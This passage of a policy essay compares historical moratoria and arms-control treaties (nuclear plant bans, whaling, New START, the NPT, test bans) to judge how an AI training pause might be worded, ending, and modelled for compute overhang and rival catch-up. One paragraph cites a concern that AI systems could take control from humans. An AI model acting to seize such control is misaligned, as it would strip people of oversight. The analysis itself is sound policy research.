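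Sixteen states have restricted new nuclear plants at some time since the 1970s, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024). Many made new plants wait for a permanent nuclear waste site. Six states (Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana, West Virginia, Illinois and New Jersey) have fully repealed their restrictions since 2016, according to *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, a guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group.

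None of the six waited for a permanent waste site, which still doesn't exist. Wisconsin banned new plants in 1983 until the federal government had a long-term plan for the waste, but it lifted the ban in 2016 without such a plan, according to e-mc2.gr's *It Just Got Easier to Build Nuclear Power Plants in Wisconsin*. In April 2026, New Jersey dropped a disposal requirement that nobody could meet and instead required safe storage that complies with federal rules, according to Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026). Plants can already store their used fuel, so a builder can meet the new condition.

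The repeals followed changes in what legislators wanted. In 2009 the industry tried to overturn bans in six states, including Wisconsin, Kentucky, Illinois and West Virginia, and failed in all six, according to Electricity Forum's *Nuclear lobby goes 0-6 in overturning state bans*. All four named states have since repealed their bans. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which supports nuclear power, attributes the recent repeals to rising demand for electricity, climate goals and the hope of new jobs.

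These repeals show that a halt with no end date can be undone, though the process can be slow. Wisconsin's halt lasted 33 years, and New Jersey's restriction dated from the 1970s. Illinois allowed small reactors in 2023 and lifted the rest of its ban at the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*. A New York state senator was planning to propose a new moratorium, limited to two years.

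### Whaling: a review that did not end the halt

The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits for its member countries. By the 1970s whalers had hunted several species close to extinction, and the commission's scientists often disagreed about how many whales were left. In July 1982 the members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to cut all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season.

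Under the same decision, the commission would assess by 1990 "at the latest" how the halt had affected whale stocks and consider setting other catch limits. But the members did not specify how many whales would be enough for whaling to resume. The commission would not have to allow whaling again, whatever the scientists found, and any new limit would need three quarters of the votes.

The scientists did much of what the members had asked. Around 1990 they estimated the number of minke whales in the Southern Hemisphere at about 760,000, though they later lowered the figure. They also developed a cautious method for calculating safe catch limits. In 1993 the commission declined to adopt it, and Philip Hammond, who chaired the scientific committee, resigned in protest. The commission accepted the method the following year but would not use it until members had agreed on inspections and other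 controls. Those talks reached an impasse in 2006.

Some countries hunted whales anyway. Norway had formally objected to the 1982 decision, so the decision did not bind it, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission and later rejoined with a reservation that let it hunt. Japan withdrew its objection in the 1980s under American pressure, then killed whales under permits for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as research.

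In September 2018 Japan proposed a package that would have allowed some commercial whaling, and lost the vote 41 to 27. Japan left the commission on 30 June 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. The moratorium still binds most of the remaining members.

The 2018 vote shows how much the default outcome mattered. Of the 68 votes cast, Japan would have needed 51 to set new catch limits, and it got 27. But if the moratorium had been about to expire and its supporters had needed three quarters of the votes to renew it, their 41 votes would have been ten too few. Each side had enough votes to block the other, and under the 1982 decision a deadlock left the moratorium in place.

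### What separated the short halts from the long ones?

The table lists what each halt was waiting for, who judged it, and whether anyone had set a date for a decision.

| Halt | What had to happen | Who judged it | Date for a decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Better evaluation of the hazards, or adequate containment | Scientists, then the NIH | A meeting early in 1975 | Most work resumed after seven months |
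| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Adoption of a new federal policy | The White House and health department | None | The pause ended after 38 months |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | Completion of a new federal policy | The White House | 120 days | The policy came almost 11 months late and banned much of the work |
| California nuclear plants, 1976 | Federal approval of a demonstrated way to dispose of waste | The state Energy Commission, subject to the legislature | None | Still in force after 50 years |
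| Commercial whaling, 1982 | A vote for new catch limits | Commission members, by three quarters | A review by 1990 | Still in force, without Japan |

The cases differ most clearly in who could meet the condition. Biologists could design containment themselves. In 2014 the government that had to write the policy also paid for the research, and many of its scientists wanted the work to continue. Reactor builders in California had to wait for federal officials to solve a problem that Nevada had strong reasons to keep unsolved. Whaling countries needed votes from governments that opposed whaling.

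But control over the condition helps end a halt only if the people who have it want to resume. The White House could complete the 2025 policy at any time, and it chose to prohibit much of the research. This case also shows that a halt can continue after its condition is met if the order says "at least until".

Naming a body to decide was not enough to end a halt. California named the Energy Commission and gave it a detailed procedure, but the commission could not make a favourable finding without federal approval. The whaling commission had scientists, regular meetings and full authority to lift its moratorium, but did not lift it. A named body mattered more in the 2014 gain-of-function case, where it could meet the condition by its own decision alone.

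Fixed dates had mixed results too. A meeting date puts pressure on whichever side would lose from a deadlock. The promise of a meeting early in 1975 gave biologists a reason to prepare proposals quickly, and they left Asilomar with an agreement. Their pause was voluntary, so each laboratory could have gone back to work if they had failed to agree. The whaling commission's 1990 deadline produced years of scientific work but no agreement on new catch limits, so the limits stayed at zero.

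Demand for resuming also differed, and may explain as much as the wording does. Whaling was a small and shrinking industry by the time the moratorium took effect. Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) quotes Ralph Cavanagh, a veteran of the state's energy negotiations, as saying that no utility there has had "the slightest interest" in building more reactors. PG&E did fight the ban in the 1970s, but the later lack of interest helps explain why the ban lasted. Once demand for electricity rose, several states repealed their bans within a decade.

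AI companies would have far more to gain from resuming than whalers or utilities did. This makes a halt lasting decades less likely than the whaling and nuclear cases alone suggest, at least where companies can lobby the legislature that imposed it. Lobbying would do less to shorten an international halt, since a company that persuaded its own government would still have to persuade the others.

Two of the five halts in the table lasted more than ten years, but five well-known cases are too few to show whether Barnett's odds were right. They do suggest that the odds depend on the condition. An AI halt that lasted until a new agency published rules would be more like the 2014 funding pause, while one that lasted until there was scientific consensus and public support would be more like California's ban.

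### Did the long halts fail?

Many opponents of whaling got the result they wanted. Some had supported the 1982 decision because whale numbers were uncertain, but others thought killing whales was wrong however many there were. In 2018 a majority of the commission endorsed a declaration that commercial whaling was no longer necessary. No survey of whale stocks could have persuaded anyone who held that view to lift the moratorium.

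Japan had reason to see this as a broken promise. The 1982 text described a halt with a review based on scientific advice, but many members later treated the halt as permanent. Countries considering an AI halt could refuse to join without a firm way out because of this. Japan's departure did end its whaling in the Antarctic, which its critics welcomed.

Supporters of California's nuclear moratorium have a stronger claim to have kept to their terms. They said in 1976 that the state should not create more waste until there was somewhere to put it, and there still isn't. Haakon Williams of the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, said in Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium* that "California’s nuclear moratorium has always been contingent on finding a safe disposal method". If a halt should last as long as the danger, the ban has not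 gone on too long.

But supporters now give other reasons for the ban too. Christie also argues that new reactors would be expensive, that solar and wind power with storage make them unnecessary, and that the Trump administration has weakened federal safety rules. If the federal government approved a waste site, those objections would remain, and supporters would probably look for another reason to keep the ban.

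California's legislators are now much less worried about storing used fuel than about meeting the state's clean energy goals, according to *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026). Nuclear plants emit almost no carbon dioxide, so if the ban prevented any reactors, the state may have burned more gas instead. The 1976 condition doesn't take those emissions into account. Carlsmith's objection to very high standards of AI safety applies here too, because a condition based only on the danger of going ahead can keep a halt in place after waiting has become more harmful.

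California's 1976 ban has kept new reactors out of the state for fifty years, but some of the legislators who voted for it may not have expected it to last. They passed it days before a referendum on Proposition 15, a stricter measure that could also have forced existing plants to reduce their output. The ban was a compromise that gave voters a moderate alternative and helped to defeat Proposition 15, which they rejected by about two to one.

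## What have expiry dates done in arms control?

Most agreements between governments have end dates. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos reports on a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection. Over 80 per cent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones had end dates. An earlier Koremenos study, cited in Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*, found that about half of security treaties had end dates and that their average term was five years.

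### Why governments choose an end date

Koremenos thinks governments choose end dates mainly because they cannot predict how an agreement will affect them. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos describes an end date as a kind of insurance and predicts that governments will want it more when the future is less certain and when they dislike risk, and less when renegotiating would be burdensome. The paper's sample of agreements supported these predictions. Koremenos later noted in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) that about 60 per cent of the agreements dealt with highly uncertain subjects.

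Governments are often unsure who will gain most from an agreement. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) models governments that learn from experience how an agreement divides its benefits, and then renegotiate it.

Suppose two countries halt AI development, and each gains 4 units a year for the first five years. After that, one country, chosen by a coin toss, gains 14 a year, and the other loses 6 because its companies would have taken the lead without the halt. Under a ten-year treaty, each country ends up with either 90 or −10. If the treaty ends after five years and the two can agree to share the gains equally again, each gets 40, minus the cost of the talks. Before that cost, the average is 40 either way, but a cautious government would pay for the talks to avoid the risk of −10.

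Coffee exporters faced a similar problem in 1962, when they agreed on export quotas to keep prices up. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries with growing harvests wanted room to expand. Koremenos argues that they could not have settled this in a permanent treaty. They signed a temporary one and renegotiated it several times, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent to 30.8 per cent by 1983. Koremenos therefore judges a series of short agreements by how long the cooperation lasts rather than by the length of each agreement.

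A complete halt to AI training would be harder to renegotiate than a coffee agreement, because there would be no quotas to move from one country to another. Governments could trade compute limits or money instead. A lapse could also do more damage, because exporters can restore coffee quotas the next year, but nobody could undo the training of a dangerous model.

*Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing laws and institutions, as well as uncertainty, affect how long governments make their agreements last. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1998 that governments bargain harder over terms they expect to last a long time. A treaty with a short term may therefore be quicker to negotiate, although governments will have to negotiate again sooner.

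### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty would have continued past 1936 if no country had given notice to end it, although people often say it expired that year. The treaty, signed in February 1922, limited the battleships of five powers. Under the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the United States and the British Empire could each replace up to 525,000 tons of large warships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. These limits would last until 31 December 1936 at the earliest, and would end only once two years had passed since a party gave notice. One country's notice would end the treaty for all five.

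Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. Its ambassador explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio that kept its fleet smaller than the American and British ones. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but they had refused. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, the American secretary of state, Hull (1934), accepted that "any nation has the right not to renew a treaty". The treaty did not need to be renewed, but the other four powers could not keep it in force once Japan wanted it to end.

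The treaty also required the United States to arrange a conference after eight years to consider new technology, and the parties to meet within a year of any notice to end the treaty. They met in London in late 1935, but Japan walked out in January 1936 when the others would not let it have an equal fleet.

Japan's navy began designing larger battleships while the limits were still in force. In November 1937, less than a year after they ended, it began building the *Yamato*, which displaced nearly twice the treaty's maximum of 35,000 tons. Finke warns that AI developers might prepare for the end of a limit in the same way.

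The fixed term probably did more to keep Japan in the treaty than to let it out. Japan could not lawfully end the treaty before the end of 1936. An ordinary withdrawal clause would have let it leave several years earlier, when its relations with the other powers worsened after its 1931 invasion of Manchuria. Finke considers the treaty a relative success and, partly for that reason, would omit a withdrawal clause from an AI agreement if no country outside it could catch up.

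### From START I to New START

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, for five years. When the limits expired in October 1977, both governments said they would keep observing them while they negotiated a replacement.

Their 1991 treaty, START I, required much deeper cuts and allowed detailed inspections. It took effect in December 1994 and was to last 15 years, and the two sides could agree to extend it for five years at a time. By 2009 both had far fewer weapons than it allowed, and both wanted a new treaty. Russia also disliked some of the inspections, including the permanent American presence outside its missile factory at Votkinsk.

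The United States and Russia began negotiating a replacement for START I in the spring of 2009, but did not finish before it expired on 5 December. The day before, Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised to keep working together in the spirit of the old treaty. Its replacement, New START, took effect on 5 February 2011. For the 14 months in between, neither side could carry out treaty inspections, but neither used the gap to build up its forces. A 2002 treaty still required both to reduce their warheads by the end of 2012, though it did not provide for inspections.

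New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It was set to last ten years, with one possible extension of up to five. President Trump's first administration spent 2020 seeking a broader deal that would include China. When President Biden took office in January 2021, the treaty had 16 days left. He and President Putin agreed to the full five years, and the extension took effect two days before the treaty would have expired. Biden did not need the Senate's approval, because it had accepted the extension clause when it approved the treaty.

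New START's numerical limits lasted longer than the means of verifying them. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits, and the United States then stopped sharing much of its own data. For its last three years, the treaty relied more on the two countries' promises than on verification.

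In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea, but the two governments never made a formal agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed no second extension, so keeping the limits binding would have required a new treaty and a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two countries discussed a successor. After those six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the two countries were not in dialogue. It said Russia had offered to keep the main limits in place, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China.

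In July, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said Washington was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti in *Гатилов: СНВ-3 не был продлен в феврале из-за позиции Вашингтона* (2026). But he said it had confirmed that it was ready to return stored warheads to service and convert some of its aircraft to carry nuclear weapons again. By late September, the Kremlin's spokesman thought talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

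Trump, Putin and President Xi of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept limits now. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

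New START is the clearest case here of an end date doing harm. If the treaty had continued by default, Trump would have had to withdraw openly to get out of it. He might have done so, since he left several other agreements, but he could also have kept the limits in force while trying to bring China in.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Many of the limits had their own end dates. For ten years, Iran could use no more than 5,060 centrifuges to enrich uranium. For 15 years, it could not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power stations, or keep more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Inspectors could track the output of its uranium mines and mills for 25 years. Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons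 had no end date.

Supporters thought 10 or 15 years of tight limits was far better than none, and expected inspections to continue afterwards. Critics objected that Iran only had to wait. After 15 years it could lawfully build an enrichment industry large enough to produce material for a bomb within weeks.

In January 2018, President Trump demanded that the limits in the Iran nuclear deal never expire. In May he took the United States out of the deal, more than 12 years before its cap on enrichment was due to end. He called the deal's sunset provisions "totally unacceptable", though he also objected to its inspection rules and its lack of limits on Iran's missiles.

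Trump left the deal because its limits would end in 2031, and he expected renewed sanctions to force Iran into a stricter agreement. The sanctions did not produce one, and the withdrawal led Iran to begin exceeding the limits in 2019, more than a decade before they were due to end. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, most of the way to weapons grade. That month Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

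Another end date in the deal had the opposite effect and pushed governments to act. The UN Security Council had lifted its sanctions on Iran, but a party to the deal could bring them back by reporting a serious violation. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. The power to restore sanctions this way was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

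Britain, France and Germany offered to postpone that deadline by up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They had no agreement by 28 August, so they started the 30-day process. On 19 September, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

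Iran, Russia and China do not accept the sanctions as valid and said on 18 October that the Council's restrictions had ended on schedule. The European governments and the United States consider them in force. The Europeans might have waited longer if they could have restored sanctions at any time, but their power to do so was about to expire, and waiting would have meant losing their main means of pressure.

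### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, began with a fixed term and now has no end date. Under it, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and those that have them promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to be permanent from the start, but America's European allies refused.

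The allies' reasons resemble those a government might have for refusing an AI halt with no end date. According to Onderco, German officials feared that the treaty would prevent their industry from keeping up with modern technology. Switzerland thought a permanent commitment hardly conceivable in a field changing so fast, and was unwilling to bind itself if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. The Italian delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset" that might burst.

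During negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, except for countries that gave six months' notice. The Soviet Union objected that this made leaving too easy. Germany wanted a term of five to ten years, but the two superpowers settled on 25, perhaps because the nuclear age was then about 25 years old. Koremenos notes that governments were still negotiating the treaty's duration six years after the talks began.

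The resulting clause strongly favoured continuing the treaty. After 25 years the parties would hold a conference to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The conference could not choose to end the treaty at once. A majority of all the parties could decide for everyone, so a country that voted against extension would still be bound unless it withdrew. The parties' legislatures had approved this procedure when they ratified the treaty, so governments did not need their approval again for an extension.

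The Italian formula would have let each government decide at the end of every term whether to stay in the treaty. One departure could have encouraged a rival to leave too. Under the majority rule, 90 of the 178 parties could extend the treaty for all of them in 1995.

By then the allies who had insisted on the 25-year term no longer wanted to use it. American security guarantees had reassured them, and nuclear weapons had become less attractive to much of Europe. The pressure came instead from developing countries in the Non-Aligned Movement, which complained that the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. So an end date can give leverage to parties other than those who bargained for it.

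The critics discussed three alternatives to a permanent treaty. Under a "green light" extension, the treaty would run for a series of fixed periods, and the parties would have to vote to begin each new one. Under a "red light" extension, each period would follow automatically unless a majority voted to stop. A conditional extension would depend on progress towards disarmament.

The United States campaigned for an indefinite extension, and more than 100 countries co-sponsored a Canadian proposal for one. Indonesia and several other countries proposed repeated 25-year periods instead. Supporters of indefinite extension had enough votes to pass it, but they wanted to avoid a divided result that could weaken the treaty's authority, which gave the critics bargaining power. On 11 May 1995 the conference adopted the indefinite extension without a vote, as part of a package.

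In return, countries without nuclear weapons got a stronger review process, with a conference every five years and preparatory meetings before each one. They also got a statement of goals that called for a treaty by 1996 to ban all nuclear tests, talks on ending the production of material for bombs, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals. Arab countries got a resolution, sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia, that supported a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

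Governments have delivered only part of this. They finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to take effect, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Talks on bomb material have produced no treaty, and the Middle East has no such zone. The five-yearly conferences continue, but those in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

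The countries seeking disarmament gave up their strongest bargaining position in exchange for promises they could not enforce. A second 25-year term would have given them another decision on extension in 2020. But their leverage was always limited, because most of them also depended on the treaty to keep their neighbours from getting nuclear weapons. Few could credibly threaten to let it end, though they could threaten to make the extension unpleasant.

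The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's permanence did not stop North Korea from leaving. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended the withdrawal before it took effect, and left in 2003, although many governments do not recognise its departure as valid. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. No other country has withdrawn from the treaty.

### Unlimited treaties that ended anyway

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 strictly limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Each side feared that the other might be willing to attack first if it could defend itself. The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

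In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. According to Finke, Bush argued that the treaty kept the United States from protecting its people against terrorists and hostile states, and that the Soviet Union no longer existed. The treaty ended in June 2002, after almost 30 years. The next day, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement to cut nuclear weapons further that had never taken effect.

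The treaty's lack of an end date may have helped it survive the 1980s. President Reagan wanted to build a large missile defence system, and his officials tried to reinterpret the treaty to permit more testing. Opponents in Congress defended the treaty as it stood. If it had been due to expire in 1987, they would have needed Reagan's cooperation to renew it.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty also had no end date. From 1988 it banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and Russia denied it. American officials also worried that China, which had never joined the treaty, was building many such missiles.

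In February 2019, the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the American military tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. The notice period gave the two governments time to settle their dispute, but neither changed its position. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles before the United States did, then dropped that promise in August 2025.

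Both treaties lasted about 30 years, twice as long as START I or New START. That comparison overstates the benefit of omitting an end date, because governments do not choose durations at random. If Koremenos is right, they set end dates when they already expect circumstances to change. A fixed-term treaty may then end sooner because of the uncertainty that led governments to limit its term, rather than because of the date.

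### Nuclear test moratoria

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for a year while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a permanent ban. The halt would begin with the talks on 31 October, and he would renew it year by year if the negotiators made progress on inspections. The Soviet Union tested twice in early November, and then all three countries stopped testing.

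Eisenhower later extended the American halt to the end of 1959. When that date arrived, he declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice before it did. France, which had not joined the halt, was the only country to test in the next 20 months. Like the flu researchers in 2012, the other governments continued their halt after its end date had passed.

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out dozens of tests that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. A series that size takes months to organise, so Soviet scientists must have prepared while the halt was still in place. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks, but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until the following April. President Kennedy concluded that he should never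 again offer "an uninspected moratorium".

The end date had little to do with this collapse, since it had passed long before. The governments had relied on each other's word, with no inspectors at the test sites and no requirement to give notice before testing again. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty with no end date that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to verify a ban on them.

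### A halt that changed its own terms

In 1992 Congress passed a law that halted American nuclear testing for nine months, until 1 July 1993, and set conditions on testing after that. The president could then allow up to 15 tests by the end of September 1996, mainly to check that weapons were safe, provided he first reported to Congress. After that month, the United States could not test unless another country did.

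| Period | What the law allowed |
|---|---|
| October 1992 to June 1993 | No tests |
| July 1993 to September 1996 | Up to 15 tests, after a report to Congress |
| From October 1996 | No tests unless a foreign country tests |

Congress thus set a date for the default to change. At first the halt would lapse into limited testing, but after that date it would continue until a stated event occurred. The event was easy to verify, because monitoring stations around the world can detect all but the smallest underground explosions.

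President Clinton never used the 15 tests. He extended the halt in July 1993 and kept extending it, even after China tested that October. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, which met the law's condition and lifted the ban, but the United States still did not resume testing. It had begun spending billions of dollars on computer simulations and laboratory experiments that let scientists maintain old weapons without exploding them.

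The law's condition made testing legal but gave no one a reason to test, whereas AI companies would already have reasons to resume training. The American halt also became easier to keep as scientists developed a substitute for testing. An AI halt would likewise be easier to extend if safety researchers could learn what they needed from smaller models.

The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 23 September 1992. On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said three days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The test ban treaty, which the United States has signed but not ratified, is not in force. The main barrier to an American test is therefore policy, which a president can change.

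### How much did the end dates matter?

Imagining the same agreement with the opposite duration rule can help show what effect the rule had. The table lists the main cases with what might have happened under the opposite rule. The last column contains judgements, since nobody can rerun the events.

| Agreement | Rule on duration | What happened | Likely result under the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|
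| Washington Naval Treaty | Continued after 1936 unless a party gave notice | Japan ended it | The same, since Japan would have refused renewal |
| START I | Expired after 15 years unless extended | A 14-month gap before New START | No gap in inspections |
| New START | Expired after 15 years, including one extension | No binding limits since February 2026 | Possibly survival, since someone would have had to withdraw |
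| Iran nuclear deal | Different dates for different limits | The United States left before most limits expired | Uncertain, since Iran might never have agreed |
| NPT | A majority had to choose an extension after 25 years | Permanent since 1995 | Survival, but without the 1995 promises |
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited, with withdrawal | The United States left in 2002 | Possibly an earlier end, in the 1980s |
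| INF Treaty | Unlimited, with withdrawal | The United States left in 2019 | The same or an earlier end |

A treaty's duration mattered most when governments were undecided or could not agree on improvements. Washington and Moscow both spoke favourably of the New START limits in late 2025, but the treaty expired because they did not reach an agreement to keep them. Duration mattered least when one party had firmly decided to leave. Japan wanted a larger fleet than the interwar naval treaties allowed, and different wording on duration would not have changed that.

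Whether these agreements survived depended more on their value to their parties than on how long they were set to last. The NPT survived because most of its members were safer if other countries stayed bound by it. The ABM and INF treaties ended when the American government decided it would be better off without them. An AI halt could end the same way if one country came to believe it could build superintelligence safely before its rivals.

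Rivals outside an agreement can also make it less valuable. China was not a party to INF or New START, and American officials cited this when arguing against both treaties in their existing form. An AI agreement between only the United States and China would face the same problem if a third country began to catch up.

A treaty can also remain in force while a party breaks it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no end date, and Finke finds that none of its 189 parties has withdrawn. But it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for most of two decades after signing it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. An AI treaty could likewise stay in force for years without stopping the race if China or the United States trained forbidden models in secret.

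Few arms control treaties have ended because they succeeded. Finke examined eight international agreements, including the main nuclear treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention, and found that none had specific criteria for ending it once its purpose had been achieved. The agreements let unhappy members leave, and some let the parties vote on an extension. Governments that wanted an AI halt to end when development became safe would find no tested model for that condition in these treaties.

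## What changes in AI while a pause runs?

An AI pause stops companies from training more capable models, but it may not stop much else. Factories keep making chips, rivals keep learning from the leader's work, and safety researchers keep looking for ways to control the next models. All of this affects how dangerous it will be to resume training. Nobody knows how fast these changes will happen, so anyone who sets an end date in advance has to guess how great the danger will be by then.

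### Chips keep accumulating

Suppose the compute available to AI companies doubles every six months, and a pause stops them from training frontier models but not from buying chips. After a six-month pause, they would have twice as much compute as when it began. After a five-year pause, or ten doublings, they would have 1,024 times as much.

Research would speed up by a smaller factor than compute, partly because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that research capacity grows as the square root of compute, so a company needs four times the compute to work twice as fast. After five years, companies would have 32 times their original research capacity.

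Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies this to a stretch of development that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field. At full speed, companies would need 18 months to cover it. If they paused at the start and then resumed at full speed, Gan's equations imply they would need 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/C) months, where C is the factor by which their research capacity grew during the pause.

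| Length of pause | Compute at the end | Research capacity at the end | Months needed after resuming | Net delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 1× | 18 | 0 |
| 6 months | 2× | 1.4× | 14.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 4× | 2× | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| 2 years | 16× | 4× | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 years | 64× | 8× | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| 5 years | 1,024× | 32× | 1.0 | 43.0 |

On these assumptions, a six-month pause delays the final milestone by only about ten weeks, because companies make up the rest of the lost time after they resume. After a five-year pause, companies would do in one month what would otherwise have taken 18 months. Safety researchers would have had five more years to prepare, but then only weeks to study each new kind of model. Researchers call the unused computing power that builds up during a pause a compute overhang.

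Compute might grow more slowly than this during a pause. Ten more doublings would take enormous amounts of money and electricity, and companies that cannot train new models may order fewer chips, though they would still need them to serve customers. If compute doubled only once a year, a five-year pause would end with 32 times the compute and about 5.7 times the research capacity.

If the pause also limited chips, so that companies had no more compute at the end than at the start, they would still need 18 months after resuming, and each month of pause would delay the milestone by a full month. But better algorithms could get more out of the same chips, and chipmakers could design faster ones to sell after the pause, unless governments also restricted that research, as Scher and colleagues propose. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act would reduce the overhang without pausing training.

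### How much delay would milder limits cause?

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects of several measures that would slow AI research without stopping it. In Lifland's median forecasts, even a two- or three-month waiting period delays the main milestones by less than half a year.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one large training run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
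| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same milestones |
| 15 per cent cap on compute for making models more capable | About a year |

The late training run causes so little delay because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the model predicts. The forecasts for the longer waiting period assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model, which Lifland calls generous. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would cause a delay of 126 days, which is in the same range.

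*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the cap, under which companies would shift compute from improving their models to serving customers and doing safety research. In its example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute to make models more capable. Cutting this share to 15 per cent would leave less than a quarter as much compute for that work. If the company's total compute doubled every six months, the amount used for that work would return to its earlier level in just over a year, which is close to the paper's estimate.

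Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking control from humans. They want governments to use the year to set up a longer-lasting arrangement, such as an international treaty. If the negotiations took longer than a year, the cap would have the same problem as a one-year pause.

### How fast would a rival catch up?

If only one country pauses, its rivals can keep going. Gan models a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion (learning from or copying the leader). Diffusion slows as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy.

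As a simplified example, suppose the leader has stopped 100 points ahead of a follower. The follower gains 3.4 points a month from its own research, and diffusion closes 13.25 per cent of the remaining gap each month. At first the follower gains almost 17 points a month, a rate that would close the whole gap in six months. But diffusion adds less as the gap shrinks, so when the gap is down to 50 points, the follower gains only 10 a month. Catching up would take about 12 months in total.

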